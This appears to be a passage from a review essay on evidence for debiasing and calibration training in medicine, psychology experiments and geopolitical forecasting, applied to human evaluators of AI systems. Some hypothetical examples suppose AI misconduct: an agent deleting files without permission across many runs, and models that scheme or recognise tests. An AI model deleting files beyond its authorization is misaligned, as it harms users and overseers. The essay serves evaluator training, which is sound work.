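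Sherbino, Kulasegaram and colleagues, in *Ineffectiveness of cognitive forcing strategies to reduce biases in diagnostic reasoning* (2014), tested diagnoses directly. They gave 145 final-year medical students in Canada a 90-minute seminar, with practice cases and feedback, on availability bias and search satisficing, which means stopping the search after finding one problem. A comparison group of 46 students used the time for private study. Both groups took a computer-based examination at the end of their four-week placement, more than three weeks after the seminar.

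Two of the test cases had a second diagnosis to find. Of the trained students, 52% looked for one, compared with 48% of the others. Among those who looked, 54% of the trained students and 48% of the others got it right. In two other cases, the obvious diagnosis was wrong and an uncommon one was right. In each group, 45% found the correct diagnosis. None of the differences between the groups was statistically significant.

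In two more cases, each with only one diagnosis, 64% of the trained students and 77% of the others reported a second. The trained students reported a nonexistent second diagnosis in these cases more often than they looked for a second diagnosis in the cases that had one. They had learned that they should search, but they couldn't tell a real second problem from an imaginary one. An evaluator with the same weakness who was warned about missed faults would flag harmless transcripts.

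Sherbino and colleagues did not assign students at random. With their sample size, they had an 80% chance of detecting a 20-point difference, so they could easily have missed a benefit of five or ten points. They also suggest that experienced doctors might benefit more than students, because forcing strategies interrupt fast intuition, which beginners may rarely use.

In *A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias*, O'Sullivan and Schofield (2019) randomly assigned participants, including experienced doctors, to answer questions online about ten short cases with or without a tool called SLOW. Its letters prompt a doctor to ask whether they are sure, look for what is lacking, consider the opposite and imagine the worst case. Most of the cases misled people, as intended. Participants who had to work through the prompts after each case got an average of 2.8 right, against 3.1 for those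 without the tool. The 95% confidence interval, the range of true differences that fit the data reasonably well, ran from 0.94 fewer correct cases with the tool to 0.45 more. That range excludes the gain of about one case in ten that O'Sullivan and Schofield had hoped for.

The researchers had planned for about 168 participants, but only 76 of the 300 people they recruited gave usable answers. If the prompts drove away a particular kind of participant, the two groups were no longer comparable. The tool also did not slow people down significantly, so some may have clicked through it without thinking. Only one participant solved the case about base rates, and a prompt to slow down is little help to someone who has never learned to combine a base rate with other evidence.

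O'Sullivan and Schofield also listened to 20 students and doctors as they reasoned aloud, most of them using the tool. The users liked it, and some made safer plans for the patient even when their diagnosis did not improve. A similar effect might be useful in AI evaluation, where an assessor who wrongly believes a model is safe could still recommend a cautious release. The interviews can't show that the tool makes plans safer, because the researchers judged the plans themselves and there was no randomised comparison.

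### Why a few trials found a benefit

Two trials of the TWED checklist, which Chew and colleagues ran with medical students in Malaysia, gave different results. *Educational strategies in the health professions to mitigate cognitive and implicit bias* (Thompson, Bujalka and colleagues, 2023) summarises both. TWED stands for threat, what else, evidence and dispositional factors, the last of which covers the doctor's own state of mind. In 2016, 21 students who had taken a 90-minute tutorial scored an average of 18.5 marks on five cases, against 12.5 for 19 students who had not. The difference is about 1.6 standard deviations, which is very large for such a short lesson. In 2017, 48 students with a two-hour tutorial had a median score of 18.65 out of 30, against 18.15 for 40 others, a difference that chance could easily explain (p = 0.159).

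Differences between the tests may explain the contrasting results. In the 2016 test, students got credit for naming a second, more serious diagnosis, which is what the words "threat" and "what else" prompt people to do. In the 2017 test, participants were given a diagnosis and judged how new information changed its probability. A checklist may help people think of more possibilities without improving how they choose between them. Thompson and colleagues classify both studies as quasi-experiments, a design that usually lacks random assignment, so the groups may also have differed from the start.

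The strongest evidence for bias teaching comes from mental health care. *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Cognitive Debiasing Improves Assessment and Treatment Selection* (Jenkins and Youngstrom, 2016) tested 137 professionals on written cases. Hartigan and colleagues report that those trained in cognitive errors and debiasing were more accurate and made fewer diagnostic errors than the control group. The training covered only bipolar disorder in children, so participants could connect each warning with the kind of case in which it mattered. The trial does not show whether the training would also help with other disorders.

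Hartigan and colleagues describe a less successful attempt by Smith and Slack, who taught family medicine residents about debiasing in a workshop. Teachers then helped the residents apply the ideas to real patients with new complaints. The residents became no better at recognising when they were at risk of bias.

These trials give little support to lessons on bias in general, though the one trial that tied such lessons to a particular disorder had encouraging results. Many teachers still favour teaching about bias. Le, Deng and Le (2026), in *10 tips for clinical educators in designing and delivering learning experiences*, attribute diagnostic errors more to flawed reasoning than to inadequate knowledge. *Teaching common cognitive biases and associated errors in veterinary neurologic diagnosis* recommends discussing biases with students, but acknowledges that many debiasing methods have had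 little or no effect on accuracy.

### Reflection and checklists during a diagnosis

In deliberate reflection, a doctor returns to a case, lists the findings for and against the first diagnosis, does the same for the alternatives, and then decides again. In most trials, researchers tell participants to do this while they work on the test cases, so the results measure the effect of using the procedure rather than the effect of training.

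Reflection seems to help people who already know enough. Hartigan and colleagues describe an experiment by Mamede in which deliberation made residents more accurate on complex cases but made medical students less accurate. A student who knows few diseases may talk herself out of a correct first guess. In another of Mamede's experiments, *Effect of availability bias and reflective reasoning on diagnostic accuracy* (2010), reflection counteracted residents' errors from availability bias.

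The size of that benefit is harder to establish. *Cognitive biases associated with medical decisions* gives odds ratios for reflection of 2.03 in second-year residents and 2.31 in first-year residents, which would mean reflection roughly doubled the odds of a correct diagnosis. But the confidence intervals are symmetric around those numbers, which is normal for averages but unusual for odds ratios, so the figures may be average scores.

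In one study of reflection that involved real patients, hospital doctors used a guided tool to review cases of patients readmitted after discharge. Hartigan and colleagues report that the doctors changed how they planned discharges, and that readmissions within 30 days fell and stayed lower. The doctors were reviewing known failures, so they had outcome feedback that most AI evaluators lack.

Checklists seem to work better when they contain facts about the task. Hartigan and colleagues cite a tool meant to help doctors spot their biases when reading electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity), which did not reduce errors overall. A direct comparison supports Norman's side. In it, a checklist of questions about biased thinking had no significant benefit, while a list of 25 possible diagnoses for the case improved accuracy. For someone reading AI transcripts, the equivalent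 of the diagnosis list would be a list of known faults in tests, such as leaked answers and broken tools.

### Teaching doctors to tell similar diseases apart

Mamede and colleagues (2020) asked whether knowledge alone could protect doctors from a bias. They randomly assigned 91 second-year residents at eight Brazilian teaching hospitals to practise for two hours on either diseases that cause chronic diarrhoea or diseases that cause jaundice, a yellowing of the skin and eyes.

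For each practice case, the residents first wrote down a diagnosis. They then filled in a table of the likely alternatives, listing the findings for and against each one and the findings they would have expected but did not see. They underlined findings that several diseases shared and circled those that belonged to only one. Finally, they compared their tables with ones completed by four experts and marked the distinguishing features they had missed; the exercise included no teaching about bias.

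A week later, the residents took part in what they thought were two separate studies. In the first, they read five cases, each with a diagnosis, and estimated how likely the diagnosis was to be right. Four of the cases served only to disguise the purpose of the exercise. The fifth, assigned at random, was either inflammatory bowel disease, which causes diarrhoea, or viral hepatitis, which causes jaundice. Reading the fifth case induced the bias, because that disease would then come to mind more easily.

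In the second study, all the residents diagnosed the same new cases. Three patients had diarrhoea that resembled inflammatory bowel disease and three had jaundice that resembled hepatitis, but none had either disease. A resident who had just read about hepatitis might see it again in the jaundice cases, while the diarrhoea cases showed how well she did without that influence. Everyone had spent two hours on the same kind of exercise, so the design also controlled for effort and attention.

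The average scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, were:

| | Had just read about a similar-looking disease | Had not |
|---|---|---|
| Had practised on this group of diseases | 0.40 | 0.41 |
| Had practised on the other group | 0.24 | 0.36 |

When residents had just read about a similar-looking disease, those who had practised on the right group scored 0.16 higher (95% confidence interval 0.05 to 0.27). They also gave the misleading diagnosis half as often, an average of 0.30 times in three cases compared with 0.60. Without that reading, practice made a difference of only 0.05, which could easily be chance.

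Mamede and colleagues conclude that knowledge made the residents resistant to availability bias. The result supports Norman's view of the remedy, because residents avoided errors without any lesson on bias. It also partly supports Croskerry's view, because reading about a single case appears to have led other residents to make errors.

Still, practice might have made residents better at diagnosing those diseases whether or not anything had misled them. Ruling this out would require the benefit of practice to be reliably larger in the first column of the table than in the second. Mamede and colleagues in effect tested this by comparing "immunised" and "non-immunised" residents across all six cases, but the result was inconclusive (p = 0.17). The trial is therefore better evidence that knowledge reduces errors in misleading conditions than that it specifically blocks the bias.

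Bias does not seem to have been the residents' main difficulty. Those in the worst cell of the table lost about 2.3 of the 3 available marks, but gave the misleading diagnosis only 0.6 times on average. So even when the experimenters tried to create a bias, other mistakes accounted for about three-quarters of the lost marks.

No group in the trial received a bias lesson, so it doesn't directly compare bias teaching with knowledge teaching. It also tested people after only a week. Mamede and colleagues chose the word "immunising" partly because they expect the protection to be incomplete, to cover only the diseases practised, and to need repeating.

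### From written cases to real decisions

Almost all of these results come from written cases with a known diagnosis. Such cases let researchers count errors exactly and show that people learned something they could use on a test, but not how many errors the same teaching would prevent in a hospital. Researchers often design the cases to mislead, and nobody knows how often real cases are misleading in the same way. A habit of searching for a second problem could do more harm than good if most patients have only one.

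Written cases also leave out the search for information. Mamede and colleagues note that their cases contained everything needed for the diagnosis, whereas practising doctors must look for that information and search less well after a wrong first guess. AI evaluators also choose what to look at next, so a test that gives them one complete transcript would miss errors in that choice. Hartigan and colleagues note that most of the medical studies were small, took place at a single centre and tested students or residents. Practising doctors might respond differently.

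Evaluators could copy Mamede's exercise where reliable answers exist. For example, experts could list the features that distinguish a refusal from a broken tool or a lack of ability, such as a statement that the agent won't continue or an error message from the tool. Trainees could practise on some failures and take a test on others a few weeks later.

Nobody can yet write such a list for the hardest judgements, such as whether a model is honest or has only recognised the test. Bias teaching looks weak in medicine partly because teachers have the better option of teaching about the disease itself. Where teachers have no such knowledge to pass on, a general habit of questioning one's first conclusion could be worthwhile even if it helps only a little. The medical trials can't show whether it helps in that situation, because an expert already knew the answer to every case.

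## Laboratory experiments on general debiasing training

Psychologists have tried to teach habits of judgement meant to help with any problem, such as looking for evidence against one's own view. Most of the evidence on whether this works comes from laboratory volunteers who answered written problems before and after a short lesson.

### Warnings, descriptions, feedback and coaching

Fischhoff (1982), in *Debiasing*, reviewed attempts to reduce overconfidence and hindsight bias, the tendency to overestimate how predictable an outcome was after learning it. He compared this research to destructive testing, in which engineers push a design past its limits to learn when they can trust it. In this comparison, breaking a bias meant improving people's judgement. Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues (2015), in *Debiasing Decisions*, describe the early attempts as having had little success.

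Fischhoff proposed four kinds of training, each more demanding than the one before. If a tester's estimates of success rates stay too close to the developer's claims, a trainer using the first kind warns her that her estimates may be biased. In the second, he describes the bias and the direction in which it will pull her estimates. In the third, he gives her personal feedback, such as how far her last ten estimates were from the true figures. The fourth is coaching, in which he works through her mistakes with her, suggests remedies and has her try again.

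Warnings did little to reduce bias in these experiments. *A Little Learning* (Fischhoff and Slovic, 1978) reports eight experiments in which people were almost uniformly overconfident, even after a warning that the tasks were hard. The essay *Hindsight bias* describes an experiment in which participants judged whether a city should have taken precautions against a flood. Of those who did not know that a flood had followed, 76% thought precautions unnecessary, while 57% of those who knew found the city negligent. Among people explicitly instructed to avoid hindsight bias, 56% still found the city negligent.

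Feedback worked better in Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's (1980) *Training for calibration*. Participants made 200 probability judgements in each of 11 sessions and received comprehensive feedback after each session. Their judgements improved considerably, but almost all of the improvement came after the first round of feedback. The improvement carried over modestly to several related tasks and not at all to two others. A second experiment with only three sessions had similar results. An organisation that copied this training could therefore keep it short, but would need to check whether it helped with each new kind of evaluation.

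### Considering the opposite

Another approach is to tell people what to do instead of what to avoid. In two experiments published in 1984, psychologists asked people to consider the opposite of what they currently believed. One experiment examined how people interpret new evidence on social issues, and the other how they test a hunch about someone's personality. The instruction reduced bias more than telling people to be as fair and unbiased as possible. Materials that made the opposite possibility more noticeable also helped. People asked to be fair may think they already are, whereas an instruction to look for contrary evidence gives them a specific task.

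The same idea also reduces anchoring. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer found that experts in a real-world setting were less swayed by a number after listing reasons why it might be wrong. A tester could write down three reasons to doubt the developer's claimed score before making her own estimate.

Like most trials of reflection in medicine, these experiments tested a procedure rather than training. Soll, Milkman and Payne (2016) credit Fischhoff with the underlying distinction between improving the person and changing the task.

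### A detective game and a training video

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, which funds research for American intelligence agencies, sponsored a more ambitious attempt to improve the person. Morewedge and colleagues ran two experiments on six biases that the agency considered important in intelligence analysis. The first experiment covered:

- confirmation bias;
- the bias blind spot, or thinking oneself less biased than one's peers;
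- the fundamental attribution error, or explaining people's behaviour by their character when their situation is the cause.

The second covered:

- anchoring;
- projection, or assuming that other people think and feel as one does;
- over-reliance on representativeness, or judging how probable something is by how closely it resembles a typical case.

Participants took a test of bias, completed one randomly assigned training session, and took a second version of the test straight afterwards. Some watched a 30-minute video in which a narrator defined the biases, actors demonstrated them, and the narrator suggested remedies. Others played a computer game for about an hour. In the first experiment's game, players look for a missing neighbour and clear her of a crime, making decisions based on limited evidence. After each of three levels, experts explain the biases, and players learn how biased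 their own decisions were and do practice problems with immediate feedback.

The first experiment had 160 players and 83 viewers, and the second had 156 and 82. About four-fifths of each group of volunteers took a third version of the test online, 8 weeks after training in the first experiment and 12 weeks after it in the second. The average bias score fell by these percentages from its level before training:

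| | Game, same day | Game, follow-up | Video, same day | Video, follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 46% | 35% | 19% | 20% |
| Second experiment | 32% | 24% | 26% | 19% |

These are large effects for an hour's work. But everyone in the experiments received some training, so part of the drop in bias may have come from taking similar tests repeatedly. *Retention and Transfer of Cognitive Bias Mitigation Interventions* (Korteling, Gerritsma and Toet, 2021) describes later experiments by Rhodes in which some people watched a video unrelated to bias. They were also less biased eight weeks later, though they improved less than people who had played the games. Korteling and colleagues also reject the results for anchoring, because answers to the different anchoring questions were too weakly related to form a reliable score.

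Morewedge and colleagues tested whether training improved performance on kinds of problem it had not taught. Their game taught three of the six kinds of confirmation-bias problem in the tests. On the three untaught kinds, players improved by 0.79 standard deviations on the day and were still 0.65 better eight weeks later. On the taught kinds, the gain shrank from 0.78 to 0.24. The difference between taught and untaught kinds at eight weeks was not significant after the researchers adjusted for players' first scores. Still, a skill learned on the taught problems would be unlikely to produce a larger lasting gain on the untaught ones, so familiarity with the tests may explain some of the improvement.

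All six kinds were questions on a test of bias, and the participants knew they had just had a lesson on bias, whereas an evaluator opening a safety report gets no such reminder.

### The Carter Racing case

Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019), in *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*, tested whether training had an effect when students had no reason to think about bias. Graduate business students at HEC Paris played the game from the first experiment in a computer laboratory. In one of their ordinary courses, with different staff, they also worked on a modified version of Carter Racing, a well-known business case. Nobody told them that the game and the case were connected.

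Each student acts as the head of a motor-racing team and must decide whether to race or withdraw. Withdrawing has a large, certain cost, and racing looks attractive as long as the engine is unlikely to fail. One graph plots past engine failures at different temperatures and shows no clear pattern by itself. A second graph, drawn to a different scale, shows the races in which the engine survived. Students who compare the two can see that failure is almost certain at the low temperature on the day of the race. The case is modelled on the 1986 decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger*, which was lost because a seal had stiffened in the cold.

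Of the 108 students who had not yet had the training, 72.2% chose to race, which was the wrong decision. A majority of the 182 trained students (58.8%) also chose to race. The abstract says that trained students were 29% less likely to race, but these figures give a relative fall of 19%, or an absolute fall of about 13 percentage points.

The decision resembles releasing an AI system more closely than any task in the other bias experiments does. Someone must choose whether to go ahead, stopping is expensive, and the data on failures are misleading unless they are compared with the data on successes. Suppose a safety report lists seven runs in which an agent deleted files without permission, on tasks of every length. An appendix lists the runs without a deletion, and nearly all of them were short. A reader who looks only at the seven deletions will think that task length is irrelevant, even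 though the agent rarely completes a long task without an unauthorized deletion. The analogy has limits, because the students had all the data they needed, decided alone and risked nothing.

The experiment also did not assign students to training at random. Students chose their own training sessions, and those who chose a date before the case became the trained group. They scored slightly higher on a test of willingness to question an intuitive answer, perhaps because they were already more careful or because the game had made them so. The effect remained after adjusting for those scores and for grades. It also remained among the 94 students who played within three days of the case, before or after it: 48.0% of the trained students chose to race, compared with 72.7% of the others. A hidden difference between the groups is therefore a less likely explanation, though only random assignment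 could rule it out.

It is also unclear how long the effect lasted. Of the 57 students who had played the game at least six weeks earlier, 63.2% chose to race. That rate was not significantly higher than the rate among students who had played recently. But it was also just nine points below the untrained group's rate, a difference that could easily be due to chance with so few students.

In their written reasons, trained students gave fewer arguments for racing (an average of 1.45, compared with 2.07) but not significantly more arguments against it. Sellier and colleagues conclude that training reduced the habit of building a case for the favoured option. However, trained students paid no more attention to temperature, the fact on which the right answer depended, so they may simply have become more cautious. Sellier and colleagues tested this by controlling for students' confidence in their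 decisions, and the effect of training remained. This check is only partial, because a person can be confident that caution is right.

### How much evidence there is

Korteling and colleagues searched for studies that tested people at least two weeks after training, or tested their behaviour in a realistic situation unlike the training. They found 52 articles, of which 12 qualified. Their discussion mentions 15 experiments on retention and three on both retention and transfer, but their table lists 17 experiments in total. They accept only the Carter Racing study as a real test of transfer. Another study asked people whether they remembered deciding differently because of the training, a measure they rightly consider too subjective.

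The evidence on retention is better but narrow. Eleven of the 12 articles covered games or videos, mostly aimed at the same six biases. Many reported benefits after 8 or 12 weeks, and three of the four that compared one session with two found that playing twice helped more. The advantage of games was less consistent. In one of Rhodes's experiments, no game did better than the video after 12 weeks. Lee and colleagues found that a game was no better than a slideshow lecture, and only people who received both kept the full benefit for four weeks.

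The article by Aczel and colleagues, the only one that used neither a game nor a video, is the most relevant to how evaluators read test results. Aczel and colleagues taught people to recognise the same error in different situations, including errors about base rates and small samples. Four weeks later, people did better on four statistical biases combined, but not reliably on any one of them.

Korteling and colleagues conclude that there is not enough evidence to expect much benefit in real life. They suspect that people in successful experiments had learned a "trick", such as looking for evidence against a hypothesis, without changing their underlying thinking. Their pessimism comes partly from their theory that biases arise from how the brain evolved. They also play down the Carter Racing result by describing it as transfer in about 19% of participants, mistaking the relative fall in decisions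 to race for a share of the students.

Even if they are right about the trick, one that made an evaluator compare failures with successes every time would still help her. The Behavioural Insights Team's *Stay calibrated* (2025), a guide for practitioners, aims for good decisions despite bias, not the removal of bias. The shortage of long-term trials is a more serious objection. Korteling and colleagues want follow-ups of at least a year and warn that researchers may have left unsuccessful trials unpublished.

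### Whether knowing about a bias helps

The American cartoon *G.I. Joe* used to end with the line "knowing is half the battle". In *Knowing is Half the Battle*, Santos and Gendler (2014) proposed that scientists retire this idea, arguing that conscious knowledge rarely has much control over what people do. Ariella Kristal and Laurie Santos later wrote about this mistake, known as the G.I. Joe fallacy. As quoted in the blog post *The Cognitive Bias Paradox*, they claim only that knowing about a bias "does not always" let a person overcome it. The experiments with warnings support that claim.

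People may know more about their own biases than this argument suggests. In *Are people aware of biases in their judgment and decision-making?*, Morris, Perlmutter and colleagues tested 727 people on tasks that each produced a different bias, then asked how much the bias had affected them. Their answers correlated moderately with the actual effects (0.3 to 0.45). But noticing a bias had not been enough to protect these people from it.

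The usual reply to Kristal and Santos is that feedback and practice do more than description. Morewedge and colleagues have evidence for this. In their first experiment, they also tested how well people could recognise and name the biases. Scores rose from 35 to 69 out of 100 for people who watched the video, and from 36 to 59 for people who played the game. But the players' own judgements improved more, so an organisation that chose between the two by testing its evaluators on the definitions of biases would have picked the course that improved judgement less.

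Feedback may not explain why the game worked better than the video, because the game also lasted twice as long and may have held people's attention better. The video had an effect too, perhaps because it suggested remedies as well as describing errors. A trainer with little money could reasonably start with a video and add practice cases where reliable answers exist.

### Overcorrection

People who have learned to doubt their first impressions may also reject sound evidence. In *Categorical Confidence*, Fischhoff, MacGregor and Lichtenstein noticed a related problem in research on overconfidence. The few procedures that worked seemed to tell people which way to shift their confidence, without giving them a better sense of how much they knew. Such a shift improves calibration only in people who were overconfident, and it doesn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones.

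Suppose a reader checks 100 transcripts, 20 of them faulty. Before training, she flags 10 of the faulty ones and 8 of the sound ones, so 82 of her verdicts are correct. After training, she flags 14 faulty ones and 28 sound ones. She misses fewer faults, but only 66 of her verdicts are correct. If a study counted only missed faults, the training would appear to have worked. The extra catches might still be worth the false alarms if a missed fault could lead to a dangerous release, but judging that requires counts of both missed faults and false alarms. The medical students who learned to search for a second diagnosis raised the same kind of false alarm when they reported diagnoses that did not exist.

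PsyPost's *Rewiring decision making*, a popular account of the Carter Racing study, answers this worry by pointing out that trained students made the better choice more often. It also acknowledges that the result comes from a single field experiment. The answer is incomplete because withdrawing was the right choice for every student, so a course that made people withdraw from everything would have produced even better results.

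Researchers could settle this by giving half of the students a version in which the engine fails no more often in the cold, so racing is the right decision. If training improves judgement, trained students should withdraw more often than untrained students in the original version but not in the new one. A similar test for AI evaluators would include both safety reports with a serious hidden flaw and reports on systems that experts have good reason to consider safe, and would score the evaluators' decisions on both.

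## Field trials with forecasters and intelligence analysts

The work of political forecasters and intelligence analysts is closer to an AI evaluator's than the written problems in most bias experiments are. They put probabilities on one-off questions, such as whether a government will fall by a certain date, and their evidence is always incomplete. Unlike most evaluators, forecasters can be scored once the date arrives, so researchers can measure whether training improved real judgements.

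### A tournament with random assignment

In 2011, the agency that had sponsored the detective game began a tournament in which five university groups competed to forecast world events. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes how one group, later known as the Good Judgment Project, built experiments into its entry. In the first two years, its volunteers forecast 199 outcomes, including whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 2012. Questions stayed open for an average of 102 days, and volunteers could revise their forecasts as often as they liked. All of them had at least a bachelor's degree, and 83% were men. Their pay did not depend on their accuracy, but they could see their scores.

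The researchers randomly assigned people to a course on probability, a course on scenarios or no course. The probability course took about 45 minutes. It taught people to base their first estimate on how often the event had happened in a comparison class, a set of similar past cases. It also taught them to average estimates from polls, models and experts, and to watch for overconfidence and other biases. Later versions, each designed to take an hour or less, added advice on updating forecasts and reviewing past errors, and some political science. The scenario course taught people to imagine several futures and question their assumptions.

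The project ran the experiment for four years. It used an older form of the Brier score, which runs from 0 to 2. On a yes-or-no question, this is twice the score defined earlier, so someone who always says 50% gets 0.50. The table covers people who answered more than 30 questions in a year. It shows results for the probability course in the first year and for a combined course after that.

| Year | No course | Course | Improvement |
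|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 10% |
| 2 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 12% |
| 3 | 0.34 | 0.32 | 6% |
| 4 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 7% |

The improvements are modest, but they are statistically significant in every year and come from less than an hour of training. Mellers and colleagues also found that training improved both calibration and resolution in the first two years. The gain in resolution, which measures how well forecasts distinguish events that happen from those that don't, shows that the trained forecasters did more than lower their confidence.

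It is less clear which part of the teaching helped. The comparison group received no instruction, and in the first year the scenario course produced an 11% improvement, about the same as the probability course. Perhaps any serious course makes people take more care. However, Mellers and colleagues, whose analysis included more participants, found the probability course somewhat better than the scenario course.

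The trial also provides only limited evidence of retention. The effect lasted through tournaments of eight to ten months, but people could reread the course material at any time. An organisation could let its evaluators do the same, but it shouldn't assume they would remember the lessons without the material.

### Instruction compared with practice

Everyone in the tournament saw their scores, so the experiment can't show how much seeing them helped. The nearest comparison is between newcomers and people who had already forecast for a year. Among those without training, both groups scored 0.39 in the second year (lower is better). In the third year, the returning forecasters scored 0.36 and the newcomers 0.33, so experience had not made them better. Among the people who returned for the second year, those with training scored 13% better than those without.

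From these figures, instruction appears to have helped more than a year of scored practice. However, people chose whether to return, and the feedback was slow, so a forecaster who waited three months for an answer may have forgotten why she said 70%.

In three of the four years, people who made more forecasts per question were more accurate. In the first year, trained people made 1.58 forecasts per question, compared with 1.35 for untrained people, so the course may have worked partly by encouraging them to update. But that can't be the only way it worked, because Mellers and colleagues still found an effect of training after adjusting for the timing and number of forecasts.

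Some of the worst errors came from forecasters who failed to update. Forecasts of 100% made in the first fifth of the time a question was open were right only about 70% of the time, while those made in the last fifth were right about 90% of the time. An evaluator who becomes certain after the first few transcripts could make the same mistake if she doesn't revisit her estimate as more results arrive.

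In the fourth year, trained forecasters ticked boxes to show which lessons they had used. Using comparison classes had the strongest link with accuracy, and using the political science lessons had none. People may have used comparison classes mainly when a good one was available, so the link doesn't prove that the lesson improved accuracy. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2015) lists political knowledge among the main predictors of accuracy in the tournament, so the political science lessons, a short module on how institutions behave, may have taught too little to matter. The Brazilian residents, by contrast, spent two hours on one small group of diseases.

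### A comparison-class forecast about an AI system

Suppose a tester has to forecast whether a new model will solve a hacking exercise at least once in ten attempts. The previous model failed all ten. The developer has announced large improvements, and the tester's first estimate is 70%.

She checks her records of the last two upgrades. Each time, the old model had completely failed 40 exercises. The new model solved 12 of them after one upgrade and 6 after the other, for a total of 18 out of 80, or 22.5%. But this exercise is unusually long, and the new models solved only 2 of the 20 longest in her records, or 10%. The first group has more cases, but the second is more like this one, so she averages the two rates and gets about 16%. She then learns that the new model has solved a different long exercise in a trial run, and raises her forecast to 25%. She has to judge how large that last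 adjustment should be, and Bayes' rule, a formula for revising probabilities, can help.

If the model solves the exercise, her forecast may still have been reasonable, since events with a 25% chance should happen a quarter of the time. Mellers and colleagues give a real example, a question on whether a clash involving government forces in the South or East China Sea would kill a civilian before the end of 2011. The best forecasters started at roughly 20%, the base rate for a period of that length, and lowered their estimates as the weeks passed. In December, a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams scored 1.44 on that question, worse than the 1.31 of untrained people working alone, so a supervisor who judged the course by that question would have dropped it.

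The tester's method depends on records of similar cases, which nobody has for scheming. A developer might also change how it trains its models so much that earlier upgrades are a poor guide to the next one.

### Teams and the best forecasters

In the project's first year, the researchers also randomly assigned people to work alone, to work alone but see how other people's forecasts were distributed, or to work in teams of up to 25. Seeing other people's forecasts improved accuracy, and working in a team improved it further. Teams received extra instruction in explaining and criticising forecasts, which may account for part of their advantage.

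At the end of the first year, the researchers took the best 2% of forecasters, 60 people in all, and put them into five elite teams. If these "superforecasters" had merely been lucky, their scores should have fallen back towards the average in the second year. They stayed far ahead. For questions that were open for at least a month, the average scores for forecasts made in the middle two weeks of the second year's questions were:

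| Group | Brier score (0 to 2) |
|---|---|
| Alone, no course | 0.39 |
| Alone, course | 0.36 |
| Team, no course | 0.32 |
| Team, course | 0.28 |
| Superforecasters | 0.19 |

Joining a team helped more than taking the course, and the elite teams did better still. An organisation could reasonably train evaluators and also put them in teams, though the benefit of teamwork may disappear when an evaluator works alone.

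The superforecasters' lead can't be attributed entirely to selection, because they all joined elite teams, leaving none in ordinary teams for comparison. They also worked much harder, averaging 7.8 predictions per question, compared with 1.6 in ordinary teams. Their consistency still shows that some people are reliably better at forecasting, at least when they work that hard. To find such people among AI evaluators, an organisation would need to check many of their judgements against known answers, because a few lucky verdicts can make an ordinary evaluator look exceptional.

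### What calibration training teaches

Some courses try only to match people's confidence to their accuracy. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's volunteers improved mostly after their first round of feedback, and about a third seemed to use probabilities well on some tasks before any training. Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) inferred from this fast improvement that the volunteers had learned simple adjustments to the numbers they stated.

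*How Well Do Probability Experts Assess Probabilities?* (Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, 1980) reports a later test that supports this interpretation. Three months to a year after training, 15 of the volunteers answered 500 general-knowledge questions. So did 12 untrained people and 8 researchers and assistants who had read the literature on overconfidence. The untrained group was overconfident by an average of about 6 percentage points. The trained group was underconfident by 3 points, and the researchers and assistants, who included Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, were underconfident by 7.

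Some benefits of training seem to have lasted. Untrained people said they were certain of 22% of their answers, and 85% of those were correct. Trained people said they were certain of only 10%, and 96% of those were correct.

However, the trained group was no better at telling hard questions from easy ones. Across all three groups, people answered 58% of the hard questions and 81% of the easy ones correctly. From hard to easy questions, their confidence should have risen as much as their accuracy, but it rose 30% as much in the trained group, 37% as much in the untrained group and 60% as much among the researchers. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff suggest that the trained group may have looked well calibrated partly because the test was about as hard as their training. Evaluators could have the same problem if they practised on easy transcripts and then judged difficult ones.

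Kelly and Mandel (2024), in *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments*, tested a commercial course on 70 Canadian analysts. The online course takes three to four hours and combines quizzes, feedback and exercises. In one exercise, people who say they are 80% sure of an answer choose between winning $1,000 if they are right and spinning a wheel that gives them an 80% chance of winning it. Those who prefer the wheel should lower their stated confidence, and those who prefer to bet on their answer should raise it. In another exercise, people assume their estimate is wrong and explain why.

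Before and after the course, the analysts did two tasks about city populations. In one, they gave ranges that they were 90% sure contained the true figure. In the other, they marked statements as true or false and rated their confidence. Their ranges were much too narrow before the course and improved a good deal. But they had been underconfident about the true-or-false statements, and the course made them more underconfident.

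Averaged over both tasks, overconfidence fell from 21 percentage points to 1. The final average is so low because the analysts' remaining overconfidence on one task cancelled out their underconfidence on the other. Improvement on one task did not predict improvement on the other. Kelly and Mandel conclude that the course mainly made people less confident, and point out that its examples and warnings dealt mostly with overconfidence. The study had no untrained comparison group, and most analysts took the second test within a few days, so it provides little evidence of lasting effects.

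Kelly and Mandel cite an earlier study of more than 2,000 intelligence forecasts that also found underconfidence. A course that lowers confidence could make this worse, so an organisation should measure its evaluators' confidence on several kinds of task before choosing a course.

### Weather forecasters and useful feedback

*The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making* reports that weather forecasters, expert bridge players and professional oddsmakers receive regular feedback and show little or no overconfidence. A weather forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain learns the next day whether it rained, and soon has hundreds of similar forecasts to compare with the results.

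The example fits the view that fast, clear feedback improves calibration, but can't prove that view. Nobody randomly assigned forecasters to receive feedback, and their calibration may also come from the base rates in long weather records.

Laboratory results are mixed. Sieck (2005) describes experiments in which people judged prospective jurors and could consult a statistical equation that classified 77% of the jurors correctly. They seldom consulted it, performed worse than it did, and were highly overconfident. Neither learning the right answers nor receiving simpler calibration feedback reduced their overconfidence. More elaborate calibration feedback did, and it also persuaded them to use the equation more, which improved their judgements.

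Researchers who compared two kinds of feedback found that feedback on people's own performance reduced overconfidence but did not improve discrimination, while feedback about the task improved discrimination but made people more overconfident. A transcript reader would therefore probably need both her own record, such as "the verdicts you were 90% sure of were right 70% of the time", and an explanation of the signs that distinguish a real fault from a harmless oddity.

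### The Analysis of Competing Hypotheses

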